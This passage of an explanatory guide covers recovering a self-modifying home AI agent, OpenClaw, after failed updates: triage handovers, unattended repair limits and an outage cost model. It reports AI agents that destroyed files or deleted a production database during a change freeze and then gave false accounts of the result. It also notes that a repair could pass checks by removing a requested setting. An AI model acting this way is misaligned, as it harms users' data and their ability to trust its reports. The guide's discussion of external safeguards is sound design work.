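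Companies would prefer to start these repairs remotely. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft prepara il controllo remoto di WinRE per i PC aziendali* describes a preview feature that loads a plug-in from the company's device-management provider into the recovery environment. The plug-in can run repair procedures the company has prepared, or restart the computer into Windows. However, the provider must register the plug-in in the main copy of Windows beforehand, so it may share some faults with the system it repairs. It also runs with high privileges before Windows starts, which would make it valuable to an attacker.

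Microsoft has also reduced the need for such repairs by letting security programs run outside the kernel. The interfaces for this became generally available on Windows 11 in 2026, according to Microsoft's *Windows news you can use* (2026). If a program running outside the kernel crashes, Windows will usually keep running and can download a corrected version. Some security programs may still need a kernel component.

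Centrally prepared fixes suit faults that thousands of computers share. A self-modifying agent can produce a fault that exists on only one machine, so no company will have a fix ready and somebody has to diagnose the fault on that machine.

### Handing the fault to another agent

A coding agent can read logs and test explanations much faster than most owners. The owner can pass the problem to one by running `openclaw triage` in a terminal on the gateway's computer. As of September 2026, OpenClaw tries Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, in that order, and opens the first one that launches. The coding agent receives diagnostics from the machine and the record of any failed update. It uses its own login and its usual rules about which actions need approval.

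If an update fails while someone is using the terminal, OpenClaw offers the same handover. It shows which agent it will start and warns that the agent will use the owner's account and tokens. If nobody answers within 30 seconds, it goes ahead with the handover. If no interactive terminal is available, it only collects the diagnostics and prints the commands for a handover.

This would probably fix the misplaced setting quickly, but the travelling owner still has to reach a terminal at home. Triage provides the tools and some of the knowledge for a repair, but not remote access.

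### Unattended repair and its limits

OpenClaw's updater can also start a repair agent without anyone present. That agent runs in a loop built into OpenClaw and needs no separate coding program. It handles only failed updates, so it would not start when the chat agent restarts with a bad setting.

Repair often happens before the new version goes live. If the new version fails a check, the agent tries to repair it using a disposable copy of the data and settings, while the old gateway keeps answering messages. If the repair fails, the updater discards the new version without the family noticing. The agent's configuration changes never go live at this stage, so if the new version needs a configuration change, the updater stops and shows the owner which settings to check.

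Repair after activation is riskier because the agent works on the live installation. It happens when the new version fails verification and the updater cannot safely roll back, or when the rollback fails. After each agent turn, the updater starts the gateway if it is down or unhealthy and runs its checks again.

By default, the agent has three turns of at most five minutes and 40 tool calls each, with a total limit of ten minutes. The updater tests the installation before the first turn and after every turn. It ends the repair if the test passes, if the agent reaches a limit or if a turn brings no improvement. An agent that spends its whole first turn on diagnosis might therefore never apply what it learned.

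The repair agent may run the `doctor` command and repair files in the installation. OpenClaw forbids it to change credentials, delete data or databases, install packages elsewhere, or stop and start the gateway. The updater handles activation, restart and rollback, serving as the protected core, so a confused repair agent cannot activate its own changes. The agent can still damage the files it is allowed to edit, and the repair loop neither takes a snapshot beforehand nor undoes the agent's changes.

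### What the repair agent shares with the broken one

The independence test gives different results for OpenClaw's two kinds of AI repair.

| What the repairer needs | Unattended repair | Triage with an external coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| A way in | The updater is already running on the machine | Someone has to open a terminal |
| Credentials | OpenClaw's own model logins | The coding agent's login |
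| Tools | OpenClaw's built-in loop | A separate program |
| Knowledge of what changed | The updater's record and checks | The same record and fresh diagnostics |
| A safe version | The old package, if the data still fits it | The same package, or a backup that the owner supplies |

Unattended repair tries the default model of OpenClaw's system agent, then that model's fallbacks, then any other models that the owner's agents can use. If the update has damaged the file that holds the logins for these models, all of them may fail together. Fallback models from one provider also give little protection against an outage at that provider. If OpenClaw cannot reach a suitable model, it reports the failure instead of waiting for someone to log in.

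The configuration can also block a repair before it begins. When someone requests an update by chat, OpenClaw checks again that this person is an owner before it lets the repair change anything. If the configuration or a plugin fails to load during this check, the update stops. This is a sensible security rule, but a travelling owner's request can fail because of the file that needs repair.

An external coding agent depends on less of OpenClaw, though it may still use the same model provider. If the chat agent runs on a Claude model and triage opens Claude Code, an outage at Anthropic stops both. The owner can choose another agent with `openclaw triage --agent codex`. A different company's model is also less likely to make the same mistake about where the setting belongs.

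### When the repair agent is wrong about the result

Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, recounts two cases in which AI agents misjudged the damage they had done. In one, a user asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent treated it as successful and moved the files one by one to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. It then listed the old folder, found it empty and reported that this stage was complete. When the user asked it to undo the move, it looked for the files in the folder it had failed to create.

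The other agent, from the software company Replit, deleted a production database during a freeze on changes and then told its user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data, which he would have lost if he had believed the agent. A repairer's report can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

These are two anecdotes from 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since, but Vanlightly's argument does not depend on how often such mistakes happen. An agent with a wrong picture of the machine will plan its repair from that picture, so the error that caused the damage can also spoil the repair. Vanlightly therefore recommends recovery systems outside the agent, such as backups it cannot alter and a log that records each operation before it takes place.

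OpenClaw follows part of this advice. The repair agent finishes with a summary of its result, but the updater still runs its own checks. Those checks would have caught an agent that claimed to have started a gateway that was still down. They would not catch every bad repair, because they never send a request to the language model. A repair could also pass by removing whatever caused the error, such as the setting the owner had asked for, which would leave the gateway healthy but the family chat still without answers.

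### What a person at the machine depends on

Someone with physical access to the computer needs electricity, a screen, a keyboard and the right passwords to repair it. If nothing on the disk works, they can start the computer from a USB stick or move the disk to another computer, much as administrators did with cloud servers after the CrowdStrike update. They do not need a model provider, and a broken gateway cannot lock them out.

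A person is slower, though, and may know less about what happened. An agent that has edited itself a thousand times may contain code that no human has read. A person could use the agent's records to understand that code, but only if a copy is stored on another machine. The owner could have the computer send each change and the previous version to a rented server as the change is made. A neighbour with a spare key could then follow the owner's instructions by phone. The neighbour would also need the disk password, perhaps in a sealed envelope, and the owner has to accept that security risk in advance.

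Letting an AI agent try first does not always save time, because a failed attempt can make the fault worse. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent takes ten minutes and repairs 60% of faults, and a person then repairs the rest. Suppose also that in 5% of all cases the agent does so much damage that the person needs three extra days. If a person takes $T$ hours to reach the machine and repair it, the average outage with the agent is

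$$\tfrac{1}{6} + 0.4\,T + 0.05 \times 72 \approx 3.8 + 0.4\,T \text{ hours}.$$

Without the agent, the average outage is $T$ hours, so the agent shortens it only if $T$ is more than about 6.3 hours. The agent is therefore worth trying when the owner is on another continent, but not when the owner is in the next room and can do the repair personally. With the agent, most of the average outage time comes from the rare disaster. If the updater saved a complete copy before the agent's first turn, and restoring it took almost no time, the agent would be worth trying whenever a person needed more than about 17 minutes.

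Before leaving, the owner can rehearse the recovery by stopping the gateway, disconnecting the laptop from the home network, and trying to bring the agent back using only what they will take with them. The rehearsal should include a full restart of the computer to check whether it stops to ask for the disk password.
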